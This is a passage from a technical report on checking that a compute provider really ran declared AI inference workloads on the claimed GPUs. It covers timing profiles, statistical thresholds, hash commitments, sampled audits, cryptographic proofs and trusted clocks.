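The system around the card also makes speeds vary. *Decomposing Runtime, Kernel, and Quantization Speedups via a Matched FP16 Intermediate* (2026) split a model across RTX A5000 workstation cards and ran each workload five times. Speeds varied by 7% to 18% on workloads dominated by generation, but by only 1% on the largest batch. The paper attributes this to timing jitter on the host computer, but lacks the profiler trace to confirm it. In another test, on a shared machine with 128 simultaneous users, one run produced 164 tokens per second and the other two about 210. Those speeds include the gaps between kernels,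 so the kernels may have been steadier. When a model spans several servers, the network adds more variation. Golden and colleagues found that exchanges between servers could take up to ten times their average, whereas large exchanges within one server took nearly constant time.

### Four hundred tests at once

Suppose that the trace of one generated token lists 400 operators, and that the verifier applies a 99th-percentile limit to each. An honest run will exceed 400 × 0.01 = 4 of those limits on average. If the operators vary independently, the chance that it exceeds at least one is

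1 − 0.99^400 ≈ 98%.

A verifier who rejects a trace for a single slow operator will reject nearly every honest provider.

She could move each limit further out, so that an operator in an honest trace exceeds it only once in 40,000 runs. About 1% of honest traces would then fail. But she would need 40,000 timings of each operator to expect even one beyond the limit. And if the times are normally distributed, an operator would have to run 4.1 standard deviations slower than its mean to fail, rather than 2.3.

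Alternatively, she can keep the 99th-percentile limits and flag a run only if ten or more operators exceed them, which happens in 0.8% of honest runs. Or she can put one limit on the total time instead.

The rules are sensitive to different kinds of false trace. The table covers two kinds, under the assumption that operator times are independent and normally distributed with equal spread. In the first, every operator is about 0.45 standard deviations slow, which raises its chance of exceeding the 99th-percentile limit from 1% to 3%. In the second, five operators are 10 standard deviations slow and the rest run at their usual speed.

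| Rule for rejecting a trace | Honest traces rejected | Every operator slightly slow | Five operators very slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any operator above its 99th percentile | 98% | about 100% | 100% |
| Any operator above its 99.9975th percentile | 1% | 6% | about 100% |
| Ten or more operators above their 99th percentiles | 0.8% | 76% | 36% |
| Total time above its 99th percentile | 1% | about 100% | 57% |

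A strict limit on each operator and another on the total would cover both cases, provided the two limits share one allowance for false alarms.

The times are not independent, because a low clock slows all of a card's compute-bound operators together. With the invented figures from before, a standard deviation of 2% between cards and 1% between runs, the 99th-percentile limit for the class is 5.2% above the mean. The average honest run still exceeds four limits, but slow cards account for most of the excesses. A card that is 4% slower than average exceeds about 46 limits. Roughly 5% of honest cards would fail the ten-operator rule instead of 0.8%, and mostly the same cards would fail it each time.

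The rule for total time has a larger error. A verifier who assumes that operators vary independently will expect their errors to largely cancel over 400 operators, and will set the limit only 0.26% above the expected total. About 45% of honest cards are slower than that. She should therefore measure the limit on a total (or on a count) from whole runs across many cards, and never calculate it from the limits for single operators.

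Another fix is to estimate the card's overall speed from the trace, check that this speed is plausible for the class, and then test each operator relative to it. This makes the individual tests much more sensitive. The drawback is that a provider whose card runs 4% slow because of undeclared work looks the same as an honest provider with a slow card. Memory-bound operators may help distinguish the two, since their times hardly vary with the clock and should stay normal on an honest provider's slow card.

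Ge and colleagues observe that a single wide tolerance for numerical discrepancies lets a cheat use the full tolerance at every step. So their check adds up the small discrepancies it accepts and stops the run when the sum exceeds a budget. Larger discrepancies that survive a second, more precise check count towards a separate limit. A verifier could keep a similar account of excess time over many passes, but she would have to set the budget from complete honest runs on slow cards, for the reason just given.

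### ShadowScope's reference traces

*ShadowScope* is the fullest published test of a comparison like this, although it relies more on counts of GPU activity than on timing. It runs each program under trusted conditions and records the GPU's performance counters, including counts of instructions executed and of memory reads and writes. Small marker functions show where each kernel begins and ends. They can also carry the input size, which the software uses to pick the right reference.

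When the program runs again, the software lines up each stretch of the new recording with its reference and calculates their correlation. A value above 0.8 counts as a match. The software flags a kernel only after four or more mismatches in a row, which is another way to avoid the many-tests problem. If mismatches were independent and each had a probability of 1%, any given four consecutive comparisons would all be mismatches once in 100 million times.

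The experiments used a V100 (an older data-centre card) and an RTX 4060 (a consumer card). Each program had 100 reference traces, 100 normal traces and 100 traces from runs under attack.

| Type of attack | Card | Programs | Attacks detected, average | False alarms, average | False alarms, worst program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redirected kernel code | V100 | 7 | 96% | 9% | 25% |
| Skipped layers in a neural network | V100 | 4 | 95% | 2% | 4% |
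| Bit flips in memory | RTX 4060 | 7 | 100% | 4% | 12% |
| Deliberate slowdown | RTX 4060 | 7 | 100% | 4% | 12% |

Skipped layers are closest to what a corner-cutting provider might do. The software caught every case in two of the networks, 92% in a third and 89% in ResNet-50, the deepest of the four. These detection rates are promising for a verifier who can follow up each alarm, but a 4% false-alarm rate wrongly flags 40 of every thousand honest runs. False alarms are also far more frequent than independent, rare mismatches would produce, so the mismatches must be either common in some programs or clustered.

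Short kernels cause much of the difficulty. The counters are slow, so some kernels finish before the software has collected 20 readings, and accuracy falls with fewer than about 50. A language model's kernels often last only tens of microseconds, so they would probably have the same problem. Other programs running on the GPU also disturb the comparison. When AlexNet, an image-recognition network, ran alone, an average similarity score was 0.982 out of 1. It fell to 0.953 when more copies of AlexNet were running and to 0.897 alongside a simple program that adds vectors. According to the paper, this could raise the false-alarm rate.

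The error rates don't include differences between cards, because the experiments never compared a reference from one V100 with a run on another. They also assume the attacker is an outsider with ordinary access to the GPU, who cannot alter the counters or the data collected from them and doesn't need to touch the program on the host computer. When the provider is the suspect, it controls the counters, their data and the host program. The software also needs the provider's cooperation, because NVIDIA's tool can only read counters for kernels in the same process context, and many sites disable the counters because they can leak information about other users.

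*ShadowScope* also proposes a hardware version, in which a small unit on the chip collects the readings and compares them with the reference. In simulation, it slowed programs by 4.6% on average and added 0.03% to the chip's area. It detected a skipped layer in both networks tested. But the simulated card was a GTX 480, which has 15 processors compared with an H100's 132, and no chip with this unit is on sale yet.

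### Predicting a profile without the card

An inspector without the right card could try to predict its times from the data sheet. Detailed simulators exist, but Lee and colleagues note that a popular one can take up to 18 hours to simulate ResNet-50 on a batch of 256 images. Their predictor, NeuSight, splits each kernel into the tiles that GPU libraries use, estimates with machine learning how fully each tile will occupy the card, and caps the result at the card's peak rates. It had a mean error of 8.9% without any training data from the H100, the L4 or the 80 GB A100. Two earlier predictors had errors of 60.8% and 140% in the same comparison.

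Geimer and colleagues restrict the clock speed and the share of processors in use on a card they have, so that it resembles the card they lack, and then run the actual workload on it. They tested this with image models on 21 types of consumer GPU. Their mean error was 14.2%, compared with 25.2% for Habitat, an earlier predictor, and 45.1% for NeuSight.

The gap between NeuSight's 8.9% and 45.1% errors is probably the most useful result here for a verifier, because a predictor's published error is evidently a poor guide to its error on other cards and models. NeuSight was tested mostly on language models and data-centre cards, and Geimer and colleagues had to use a simpler estimate for some layers that it didn't support. Predictions also differed by 13% on average depending on whether an RTX 4070 SUPER or an RTX 5090 stood in for the missing card.

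A verifier also needs to know how large the rare errors are, because they determine how wide the band must be. In 99% of cases, the predictions of Geimer and colleagues were within 47% of the true time, so a band covering those cases would have to run from about 0.7 to 1.9 times the prediction. If the same errors held for data-centre cards, which nobody has shown, the band for an H100 would include an A100's times in generation, where the two cards' floors differ by a factor of 1.6, but would exclude them in prompt processing, where the floors differ by a factor of 3.2.

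A few runs on the target hardware can make a latency prediction much more accurate. In *Transferable Latency Prediction for Fast LLM Screening on Heterogeneous Edge Devices*, Tu, Mishra and colleagues (2026) trained a predictor on the Pixel 8 Pro phone and applied it to the closely related Pixel 8. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average time, it scored −0.97 at first and 0.94 after they adjusted it with a small set of runs on the Pixel 8. Phones change their clock speeds and heat up more readily than servers, so the first score may exaggerate the error to expect on data-centre cards. Still, prediction seems best suited to planning a calibration, or to filling gaps between shapes that the verifier has timed on the right card.

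### When a profile expires

Ge and colleagues' rules for their numerical check carry over well to timings. A change of GPU family, or of the trusted software that computes the reference, requires a new calibration. After a change to the training software on the GPU, they first test whether honest runs still fall within the old limits, and recalibrate only if those runs don't. The limits apply only to runs of the length they calibrated, because honest discrepancies add up over a longer run. A similar set of rules for timings might look like this.

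| What has changed | What the verifier does |
|---|---|
| Card product, power limit or type of cooling | Makes a new profile |
| Driver, firmware, library or serving software | Re-times a sample on several cards, and recalibrates if honest times leave the bands |
| Batch sizes or contexts outside the grid | Times the new shapes |
| Length of the job | Measures new limits for totals and counts |
| Nothing that anyone has declared | Repeats a fixed test at regular intervals |

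The last row guards against slow changes. Ujeniya and colleagues keep their test programs fixed so that any difference in results must come from the surrounding system, such as a patched operating system or an ageing part. They test every two weeks, but leave open whether daily, weekly or monthly tests are best. *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025) treats benchmarking individual cards as a one-time task, because a card's speed relative to its neighbours stays consistent. That may be true of the chips, but serving software can change every few weeks.

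Frequent updates also let a dishonest provider blame a failed trace on a new library it claims to have installed the day before. The verifier can prevent this by requiring the provider to declare its software versions before the run and to keep old versions available so that she can repeat the calibration.

### Who supplies the calibration runs

The provider has the most cards to calibrate with, but also the least reason to do it well. Suppose it supplies timings 10% longer than its cards need. An hour's work will then count as an hour and six minutes, so the provider can use about 9% of each card's time for something else. A careless provider might cause the same error by calibrating with old software.

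The verifier could instead calibrate on her own cards. If she rents them, though, like any other buyer of cloud GPUs, she can't be sure which card she is getting. Geimer and colleagues rented theirs from private owners and excluded any with unusual power limits or outlying speeds. This gives clean measurements, but a profile built from those cards would be too narrow for the ordinary cards in a provider's racks. A verifier should exclude a card only for a reason that would also disqualify it from the provider's service.

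The manufacturer could publish reference timings along with its peak rates. It knows the cards best, but it sells them to the provider, and in an agreement between states one side may not trust the other's manufacturer. The trusted chips that Baker and colleagues want for re-executing declared work could also serve as calibration cards, at little extra cost.

For an inspection, it is probably most convincing to calibrate on both the verifier's own cards and the provider's. The verifier measures the range of timings on cards that she bought and examined, then picks cards at random from the provider's site and runs the same fixed programs on them there under supervision. If the two sets of timings disagree, she can look for the cause before any trace is in dispute. She also has to protect the reference recordings afterwards, since anyone who can alter them can make a false trace fit or a genuine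 one fail.

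## What a commitment to the trace adds

The provider holds the trace, so the trace needs protection at least as much as the verifier's reference recordings do. A commitment prevents the provider from sending a corrected entry after the verifier questions the original. It may also support Premise 1, that the trace records the work that was done, depending on how the verifier tests the records.

### From 100,000 records to one hash

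The usual commitment is a *Merkle tree*. It relies on a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any data into a 32-byte string called a hash. Changing one character of the data changes the whole hash, and nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same hash. The customer's 300-token answer produced about 100,000 operator records, and the provider commits to them as follows.

1. It hashes each record, which gives 100,000 hashes.
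2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 50,000.
3. It repeats this until a single hash remains, after 17 rounds. This hash is the root.
4. It sends the root to the verifier.
5. The verifier picks some records at random and asks for them.
6. For each one, the provider sends the record and the 17 neighbouring hashes that she needs to recompute the root. If her result matches the root she already has, this is the record that the provider committed to.

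The 17 hashes for each record take up 544 bytes, so opening 300 records adds only 163 kilobytes to the records themselves. A record can be much larger than its hashes, and one for the customer's matrix that includes the input and output vectors takes up 37 kilobytes.

One of the hashes the verifier receives is the hash of a neighboring record. If that record contains only known shapes and a time in microseconds, she could guess its contents and confirm the guess by hashing it. A provider that wants to keep unopened records private should therefore add a long random number to each record before hashing. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a system for proving how a commercial model produced an answer, adds 256 random bits to each record.

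### How many records to open

The formula for auditing whole runs also works for single records. If a fraction f of them is false and the verifier opens k at random, she opens at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − f)^k.

If 1% of records are false, opening 300 records gives her a 95% probability of detecting at least one false record, whether the trace has 100,000 entries or 100 million. If her test recognises only half of the false records she opens, the probability drops to 78%.

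Sampling usually misses a single altered operator. Opening 300 of 100,000 records finds it with a probability of 0.3%, and reaching 95% would require opening 95,000. A provider that wants to hide a substantial amount of computing has to falsify many records, or a few that each represent a lot of computing. Song makes these larger records more likely to be checked by sampling in proportion to the amount of computing, using a table of amounts that the provider commits to in advance. But one altered operator near the end of the model can change the answer completely, so sampling suits an inspector who is adding up chip-hours better than a customer who needs every step of her answer to be right.

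Random openings also can't reveal a record that the provider left out. The verifier can work out from the declared model's architecture which operators the trace should contain, and reject it if any are missing, but she has no such list for undeclared work.

The provider must not be able to predict the sample. Some schemes derive it from the root so that anyone can repeat the check later, but then the provider can see which records the verifier will open before it sends the root, and try a different root if they would expose a forgery. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, tested this on GPT-2, a small language model, with its trace divided into 25 chunks. A sample of 10 chunks should have caught a forgery with two false chunks 65% of the time. With unlimited retries, the forgery passed after three attempts on average, and each attempt took about 12.5 milliseconds on a laptop.

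A verifier can prevent this by choosing the sample herself after she receives the root, and by accepting only one root per query. Song's alternative is to take enough samples that retrying is very unlikely to work. *FlashProve-Next* draws 105 samples from each of three pools of work. If half of a pool is bad, all 105 samples miss the bad half with probability 2^−105, so even 2^64 attempts would succeed with a probability of about 2^−41.

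### Committing to an invented time

Suppose the provider runs the customer's query on an A100, which takes 62 microseconds to multiply by the matrix, but the provider records 40 microseconds. It then builds the tree and sends the root. The verifier opens the entry, recomputes the root and finds that it matches. She repeats the multiplication and gets the recorded output. She compares 40 microseconds with her profile for the H100, and it fits. The false time passes all three checks, even though each check worked properly.

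A commitment prevents later changes to the trace, but it doesn't make the original trace true. It still somewhat limits a dishonest provider, which has to commit to all its recorded times before it learns which ones the verifier will check. The provider also can't show the customer and an inspector different versions if both hold the same root. Nor can it correct a mistake later, which may worry a covert provider more than a determined one.

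Alpay and Başaran (2026) apply the same idea to published GPU benchmarks in *Self-Verifying Measurement Records*. Hashes link each figure in their paper to the calculation behind it, and each calculation to the raw measurements. A reader can audit the archive in one pass, without a GPU or a network connection, by recomputing the hashes and the medians, and any later edit will show up. But because the audit doesn't rerun the benchmarks, measurements invented before hashing would also pass if they were consistent with one another.

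Anyone can check part of the archive by rerunning its computations, because the authors generate the inputs from published seeds. They checked a retired device's record this way on a newer device with a different architecture. The newer device reproduced every result that should carry over between devices, but it couldn't recover the old device's speeds. Similarly, a verifier can recompute the outputs in a provider's trace years later but can't recover the times, because each time is specific to one run on one card.

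### Re-running operators and checking the joins

If the verifier has the model's weights, she can rerun the operator on the inputs from an opened record and compare her result with the recorded output. A laptop can do this for the customer's matrix in a fraction of a second for one generated token, but a prompt of 4,096 tokens takes 4,096 times as much arithmetic.

Freivalds published a much faster test for large multiplications in 1977. To check that a matrix C is the product of A and B, the verifier picks a random vector x and compares A(Bx) with Cx. This takes three matrix-vector multiplications instead of computing AB. For the 4,096-token prompt, the test needs 268 million operations, about 1,800 times fewer than the full product. If C is wrong, one vector misses the error with probability at most one half. Forty vectors reduce this to less than one in a trillion and take about 2% of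 the operations of the full multiplication. The test saves nothing when the model generates one token at a time, because the operator then already multiplies a matrix by a single vector.

Correct results also differ slightly because of rounding, so the comparison needs a tolerance. The dispute procedure of TAO, a verification scheme for floating-point networks, also needs one. Alpay and Başaran set their tolerance at three times the largest discrepancy they saw in correct products on the same device. For 16-bit numbers, the tolerance was 6.1 × 10^−4. A correct product had a discrepancy of 3.1 × 10^−4. Flipping one bit in it raised the discrepancy to 2.0 × 10^−3, and computing the product in 8 bits gave 1.6 × 10^−3, so both failed the test.

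The vector has to be unpredictable, for the same reason as the sample of records. When Alpay and Başaran fixed it in advance, a result that was wrong by half its own size passed. Comparing four copies didn't expose the error either, because they agreed bit for bit. They then derived the vector from the claimed output, so the provider has to settle the output before the vector is known.

Even if every operator in a trace is correct, together they may not produce the customer's answer, because the provider could have carried out thousands of genuine multiplications on other data. The verifier therefore has to check that each operator's output is the next one's input. Lim and Yong and Song both build this into the commitment by storing each tensor that passes between two steps only once, so that both steps have to use the same copy.

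The trace's first input must also match the customer's prompt, and its last output must match the answer she received. Lim and Yong check both in every audit. In their simulated service, this check rejected an answer that the provider had altered after making the proof. Song also has the customer send a new random number with each request, so that the provider can't reuse an old answer and its proof.

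With these checks, the verifier can be fairly confident that the opened records describe real arithmetic on the right data. She can't determine from them which device did the arithmetic or how long it took, because any machine with enough memory can compute the same values at its own speed.

### Sampled paths through the network

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) combines re-running and joining in a single test that takes little computation. Its trace is a list of activations, the numbers that a network's neurons pass to one another. The provider commits to this list, and someone the verifier trusts has already published a commitment to the model's weights.

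The verifier starts from a randomly chosen neuron in the output layer. She asks for its activation, the activations of all the neurons that feed into it, and the weights between them, and checks that the numbers agree. Then she moves to one of the feeding neurons at random and does the same, until she reaches the input. An initial idea was to check single neurons at random, but a different model's activations tended to diverge only in the later layers, so a check in an early layer would probably pass even if the answer was wrong. Following a path avoids this problem because it goes through every layer.

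The method assumes *trace separation*, which means that if two models give clearly different outputs for a query, their activations also differ clearly. Suppose this assumption fails with probability at most ε₁, and the path test misses a clearly different trace with probability at most ε₂. Then a provider that runs another model and commits to that model's genuine trace avoids detection with probability at most ε₁ + ε₂.

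Anchuri and colleagues tested the assumption on two image classifiers with the same architecture, one trained to tell dogs from cats and the other dogs from squirrels. On 176,100 random paths for pictures of dogs, the average difference along a path was never below 0.070. They also compared the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B, whose weights differ by about 5%. Over 25 texts, the average difference rose from 0.013 in the first of the model's 32 blocks to 0.267 in the last. A verifier would still need to know that honest runs on different cards differ by much less than 0.013.

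They then tried to forge traces for the chat model. In about 3.5 million path tests, the difference from the true activations never fell below 0.373. This is encouraging, but it isn't quite a detection rate, because the experiments measured the distance between sets of activations, while the verifier checks whether each activation follows from the ones before it. A forged trace could be far from the honest one and still pass most of those local checks.

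The paper also acknowledges that if a provider alters one neuron in a layer of N, a single path finds it with probability 1/N. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, the verifier would need about 2,800 paths for an even chance of finding the change. The paper leaves protection against arbitrary forgeries in language models as an open problem, so for now the protocol is best suited to catching a provider that serves a cheaper model.

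Its main advantage is low overhead. On an RTX 3090, a consumer card, committing to a trace of Llama-2-7B took 5.8 milliseconds, and the 3.4-megabyte proof took 12 milliseconds to verify. The provider could do this for every query. But a valid path shows only that the activations are consistent with the weights, so a provider could compute them overnight on an old card and still pass the check.

### Cryptographic proofs of inference

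A cryptographic proof can convince the verifier that a computation is correct without repeating it or seeing the weights. The provider expresses every step as equations and produces a short proof that it knows values that satisfy them. This would remove the weakness of sampling, since one false step would make the whole proof fail. But such proofs are slow to produce. On the same RTX 3090, Anchuri and colleagues needed 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B with zkLLM, an earlier system that covers the whole computation.

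Lim and Yong reduce the computation by proving only part of the trace. The provider divides the trace into chunks, commits to the values at every boundary, and then proves the first and last chunks and a random selection of the others. Lim and Yong both work for TrueOpen, which plans to use the protocol in a commercial network.

They ran this once on Llama-2-70B, with room for only eight tokens of text. Preparing the model took 5.4 hours, which a provider would have to do only once. Computing the trace took another 13.5 hours. Committing to all 163 chunks and proving five of them took 21 minutes, and the verifier checked the result in 46 seconds. Three of the five were picked at random from the 161 chunks between the ends, so the audit had a 1.9% chance of catching a single false chunk there. Raising this to 95% would take 160 independent audits of the same fault. By the deterrence formula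 for covert providers, the penalty for one such forgery would have to exceed about 53 times the gain.

| What the proof covers | Model | Hardware | Time to commit and prove | Proof size | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sampled path | Llama-2-7B | RTX 3090 | 5.8 ms, plus openings | 3.4 MB | 12 ms |
| The whole computation (zkLLM) | Llama-2-7B | RTX 3090 | 388 s | 0.18 MB | 2.4 s |
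| 7 of 47 chunks | TinyLlama-1.1B | CPUs | 277 s | 1.9 MB | 1.7 s |
| All 47 chunks | TinyLlama-1.1B | CPUs | 1,256 s | 27 MB | 18 s |
| 5 of 163 chunks | Llama-2-70B | CPUs | 1,259 s | 4.6 MB | 46 s |
| 315 samples (*FlashProve-Next*) | Qwen3-0.6B | RTX 4070 Ti SUPER | 3,878 s | 150 MB | 12 s |

The runs used texts of different lengths, so the table gives only a rough comparison. The times for chunks also exclude computing the trace.

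Such proofs don't show which hardware ran the model. Lim and Yong's 70-billion-parameter proof, for example, passed verification although the whole run took place on CPUs. A provider could present the same proof and claim that an H100 had done the work, and nothing in the proof would show that the claim was false.

The proof also concerns a slightly different model. The equations work with whole numbers, so Lim and Yong first convert the weights and activations. In their tests on TinyLlama, the converted model and the original produced the same next token about 85% of the time. Lim and Yong point out that if a provider serves the original on a GPU and later proves a run of the converted version, the proof is not evidence that the GPU run took place.

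Song's system avoids the conversion. *FlashProve-Next* records the tensors that pass between operators while the model runs as usual in floating point. After the model finishes its answer, the system proves that randomly chosen pieces of the work are correct to within a rounding tolerance. In calibration runs on five models, all of the roughly 3.8 million pieces of honest work were within the tolerance.

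The tolerance assumes particular software settings, though. In an honest run with PyTorch's default setting for 16-bit sums, 75% of the results from two kinds of layer in Qwen3-0.6B fell outside the tolerance during prompt processing. So the provider has to declare its settings beforehand, as with a timing profile.

Song describes the resulting claim as one about possessing a valid trace, "not about which GPU executed what". An inspector may still learn something from the trace about the amount of work done. Song argues that producing a valid trace afterwards takes at least as much computation as running the model honestly, so a provider has nothing to gain by cheating first and making the trace later. That argument has some gaps. By default, the check accepts traces in which just under half the computation in each pool is bad. To lower this limit to a tenth, the provider would need 2,073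 samples instead of 315, and about 6.6 times as much proving work. Song also found that one kind of shortcut in attention could save up to 55% of the computation on a text of 32,768 tokens while staying within the tolerance. This upper limit assumes perfect knowledge of what the model could safely ignore.

Lim and Yong are more cautious and claim no lower bound on effort, even when every chunk is proved. They cite an attack in which a provider with secret weights satisfies a model's equations without doing the advertised amount of computing, though this is harder when the weights are public.

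Even if Song is right about the cost, the work could have run on undeclared hardware. A provider could produce its traces on older cards that the inspector doesn't know about and leave its declared H100s free for something else.

### Launch records from the host

The records would be more informative if something other than the provider's own software made them while the job ran. In *WarpGuard*, Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) place a trusted component on the host, the computer that sends work to the GPU. They designed it for robots and similar machines, where an attacker might take over a program through faulty sensor data.

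Just before each kernel starts, the component records

- a running count of launches,
- a hash of the kernel's instructions,
- the number and size of the groups of threads it will use, and
- the place in the host program that requested it.

The verifier compares each launch record with the kernels and settings she allows at that point. The component also traces the path execution takes inside each kernel. In the paper's test, this tracing exposed an attack that diverted a kernel into code it should never have run. The paper does not test the system against swapped kernels or altered launch settings, and its prototype only prints the launch records for a person to inspect.

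Such records support Premise 1 more directly than a commitment does, because the component records the launch itself. But the verifier has to trust the operating system, the GPU driver, Nvidia's CUDA software and the component. As with *ShadowScope*, that is a problem when the provider is the suspect, because the provider controls all four. The customer would first need an attestation that the provider hasn't modified them.

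The records also leave out much of what she wants to know. The hash covers the kernel's instructions but not the weights, so a model with the same shapes and different weights would leave identical launch records. The instructions are some evidence of the device, because each GPU architecture needs its own compiled code. They could help tell an H100 from an A100, but probably not an H100 SXM from an H100 NVL.

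The monitoring also slows the work. On a Jetson Orin Nano, a small board for embedded systems, eight neural networks ran 1.9 to 6.9 times slower with coarser tracing and 15.5 to 120 times slower with finer tracing. A verifier who compared those runs with a profile of unmonitored ones would reject them all as too slow. Recording only the launches should slow the work less, since most of the delay came from the general-purpose tools that insert the tracing code.

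The records contain no times. The running count puts the launches in order but doesn't show when a kernel started or finished. The component could add a time to each record, but the time would have to come from a clock on the provider's machine.

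## Who measures the time

Premise 2, that the times in the trace are true, depends on whose clock produced them. The clock can belong to the provider or the verifier, or it can be part of a chip that protects it from the machine's owner.

### The provider's clock

Software on the host normally reads when each kernel started and finished, and writes the times into the trace. The provider administers the host, so it can change this software or write false times into the trace itself. Reading the GPU's own counters doesn't solve the problem. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone with full control of the host can reset, forge or suppress those counters, and that even an H100 has no sealed log of its activity.

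A published profile makes a false trace easier to write, because it lists the times that the verifier expects. Keeping the profile secret would help only a little, since anyone with an H100 can time the same operators. Asking for a more detailed trace would not help much either, because a program can write 100,000 false times as easily as one. Statistical tests might expose a clumsy forgery, but they are weak protection against a provider that knows about them.

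Self-reported times are useful with a careless provider. They may also deter some covert providers, because a false time is a written claim that someone could later disprove with an employee's testimony or a forgotten log. But if the provider is willing and able to forge its times, a false claim will fit the profile about as often as a true one, so the verifier learns almost nothing from the fit.

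### The verifier's clock

A customer who times the answer herself doesn't need to trust the provider's clock. Her measurement includes the network delay in both directions, any wait in a queue, and any delay the provider adds, so it gives an upper limit on how long the work took. If her 300-token answer arrives in 1.9 seconds, she can rule out a single A100 SXM generating one token at a time, which would need at least 2.4 seconds. If the answer takes three seconds, she can't rule out the A100 or a faster card.

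She can learn more from a *timed challenge*. She sends a task the provider could not have prepared for, and accepts the result only if it is correct and arrives before a time limit. The limit has to be long enough for the claimed card to finish but too short for a slower one.

Network delay makes small differences in time hard to measure. In the earlier example of a false time, the A100 took 62 microseconds (µs) to multiply by the customer's matrix and the provider recorded 40. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so the 22 µs difference equals a round trip over 2.2 kilometres of fibre. Switches and other traffic also make the delay vary. Suppose this variation has a standard deviation of 1 ms (an invented figure). If the verifier used only this multiplication as a challenge and averaged the reply times, she would need about 45,000 challenges to tell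 the two cards apart with a 1% chance of error in each direction.

A longer task works much better. If one challenge contains 212 such multiplications, the difference between the cards grows to 4.7 ms while the network variation stays at 1 ms, so a single challenge is as reliable as the 45,000 short ones. Making the task n times as long multiplies the difference by n, whereas averaging n replies reduces the noise only by a factor of √n. Two passes through the 8-billion-parameter model would also be enough, since the two cards' floors differ by 3 ms per pass. Each step should depend on the result of the one before, or the provider could divide the work among several cards.

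The verifier also has to allow for the constant part of the delay, and she may not know the route her messages take. If she subtracts too much, a slow card will pass. If she subtracts only the time light needs to cover the known distance, an honest provider with a slow connection may fail. She can avoid this by making the task last several seconds, because the difference between the cards' run times is then much larger than any plausible error in her estimate of the delay.

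An inspector could instead put her own machine in the provider's building, where light takes 1 microsecond to travel through 100 metres of fibre and back. The delay is smaller still within a single server, where the PCIe link between the GPU and the main processor has a latency of about half a microsecond, according to *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022).

### A function that checks itself

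Ivanov and colleagues wanted to be sure that code ran unaltered on an A100, without relying on any security hardware in the GPU. Their verifier is a program on the same server as the GPU. It runs in an *enclave*, a protected area that the processor shields from the rest of the machine's software. The program sends the GPU a function that computes a checksum of its own code:

1. The verifier sends a random number to each of the A100's 108 processors.
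2. Each thread uses its processor's number to choose where in the function's code to read, and mixes what it reads into a running checksum.
3. As the checksum changes, the function rewrites some of its own instructions to match.
4. The GPU adds up the results from all the threads and returns one value.
5. The verifier computes the same value on the main processor. It accepts the GPU's answer if the values match and the answer arrived in time.

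If an attacker changes the function, the checksum will be wrong unless the GPU does extra work to correct it. The function already uses nearly all of the GPU's capacity, so this work should cause a measurable delay.

Over 100 runs, the function took 0.4941 seconds on average. The time limit was 2.5 standard deviations higher, at 0.4964 seconds, which should reject about 0.5% of honest runs. The main loop had 428 instructions. Adding one more that did nothing raised the average to 0.4977 seconds, and the fastest run took 0.4966 seconds, just above the limit.

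A correct and timely answer shows the verifier that the function on the GPU is genuine. The function then establishes a secret key with the verifier, hashes the kernel that the user wants to run, and launches it. This gives the verifier good evidence that this exact kernel ran, which also supports Premise 1. But the guarantee covers only that kernel, so each later kernel needs a new check. At half a second per check, checking the 400 operators for one token would take more than three minutes, unless the provider combined the whole model into one kernel.

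The version with the best timing results also did not rewrite its own instructions, a defence the design needs to stop an attacker from running an altered copy of the function elsewhere in memory.

| Version of the function | Time on the A100 | Share of peak speed | Time to verify on an AMD server |
|---|---|---|---|
| No self-rewriting | 0.494 s | 99% | 21.6 s |
| No self-rewriting, one added instruction | 0.498 s | 98% | 21.6 s |
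| Self-rewriting | 0.131 s | 75% | 10 s |
| Self-rewriting, with an extra inner loop | 12.4 s | 100% | 497 s |

With self-rewriting, the A100 often had to wait for new instructions, which left spare capacity that an attacker might use. The extra loop fills that capacity, but Ivanov and colleagues think it takes impractically long to verify. They did not test either self-rewriting version with an added instruction. They think NVIDIA, which knows the details of its own chips, could build a version that is both complete and fast.

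The verifier also has to know the exact GPU and its clock speed, and to trust the GPU's driver, which runs outside the enclave. The GPU she tests has to be the fastest one available. She would probably have to calibrate each card separately, because the time limit is less than 0.5% above the average and Golden and colleagues found differences of at least 1.64% between cards of the same class. Over a network with the 1 ms variation assumed above, she would have to raise the limit to keep false alarms equally rare, and roughly two in five of the altered runs would then pass.

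Later work mostly mentions *SAGE* in passing. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the software methods that researchers tried because they couldn't modify NVIDIA's chips. Monfared and colleagues cite it as one way to record measurements from a trusted host, but note that the GPU itself remains opaque.

### A clock in trusted hardware

The enclave also needs a trustworthy clock, but Ivanov and colleagues, who used Intel's SGX enclaves, don't discuss where it gets the time. *TriHaRd* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2025) explains that SGX doesn't protect its time source, a counter on the main processor. The operating system and the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) can both change the counter's value, and the hypervisor can also change how fast the counter appears to advance.

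A separate security chip does not necessarily keep better time. Bettinger and colleagues cite work in which a misconfigured chip's clock ran up to 32.5% fast or slow. A clock running 32.5% slow would record the A100's 62 µs as 42 µs, a plausible time for an H100.

Their own solution is a group of enclaves on different machines, which compare their clocks with each other and with an outside time server. The allowed drift is 15 µs per second, or about 7 µs over the half second that the self-checking function takes. This is small compared with the 200 µs between the time limit and the fastest altered run. But the method assumes that the attacker controls fewer than half of the machines. A provider usually controls every machine in its data centre, so the verifier would have to supply more than half of the machines in the group.

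Newer processors can run *confidential virtual machines*, protecting the whole machine, including its clock, from the host. Intel's version, TDX, raises an error if the hypervisor has shifted the counter. AMD's version, SEV-SNP, keeps the counter advancing steadily whatever the hypervisor does. Both suit this purpose better than SGX, although Bettinger and colleagues warn that they require trusting more code, which makes them harder to audit.

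Even a perfectly protected clock on the main processor can only time a kernel from the launch command to the completion signal. That interval includes some overhead, which matters more for a 40 µs operator than for a 5 ms full pass. The verifier would therefore do better to time whole passes with this clock.

### Four tests without trusted hardware

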